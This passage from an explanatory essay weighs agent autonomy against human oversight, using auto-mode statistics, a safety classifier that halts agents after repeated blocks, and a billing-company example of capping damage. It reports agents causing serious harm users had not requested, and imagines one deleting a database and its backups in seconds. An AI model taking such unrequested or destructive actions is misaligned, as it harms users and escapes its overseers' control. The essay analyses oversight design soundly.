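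People who want more autonomous agents reply that much of an agent's value comes from not having to wait for a person. Anthropic reports that, at its business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review than others, although the people who chose auto mode may already have been more productive. One of those customers, Nuro, leaves research agents running overnight and reviews their finished changes in the morning. Defenders also need to act quickly, because an attack by agents may be over before a person reads the first alert.

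The approval experiment strengthens this reply, because constant human involvement caught so little. Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The two groups may have been doing different work, so the gap doesn't prove that auto mode reduced harm.

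These results are good evidence against making people approve every action, but they have little bearing on whether to remove the override. Auto mode stops and prompts the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. An agent that nobody can override would need a separate and stronger justification than a small gain in speed.

People may be unable to use an override in practice, which is a harder problem for both sides. OpenAI was in this position while nobody there knew about the attack. An agent can become almost fully autonomous in this way because people stop watching it, even if nobody decided to build it that way.

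The billing company can work out how much damage its agent could do before someone stops it. Suppose the payment provider limits the agent's refunds to $200 an hour and, in rehearsals, stopping the agent at night took up to six hours from the first bad refund. The company would then lose at most $1,200 overnight, which it may well accept. But nobody could react in time to stop an agent that can delete the customer database and its backups in nine seconds, so the company should withhold permission to delete them, however well the agent behaved in tests.
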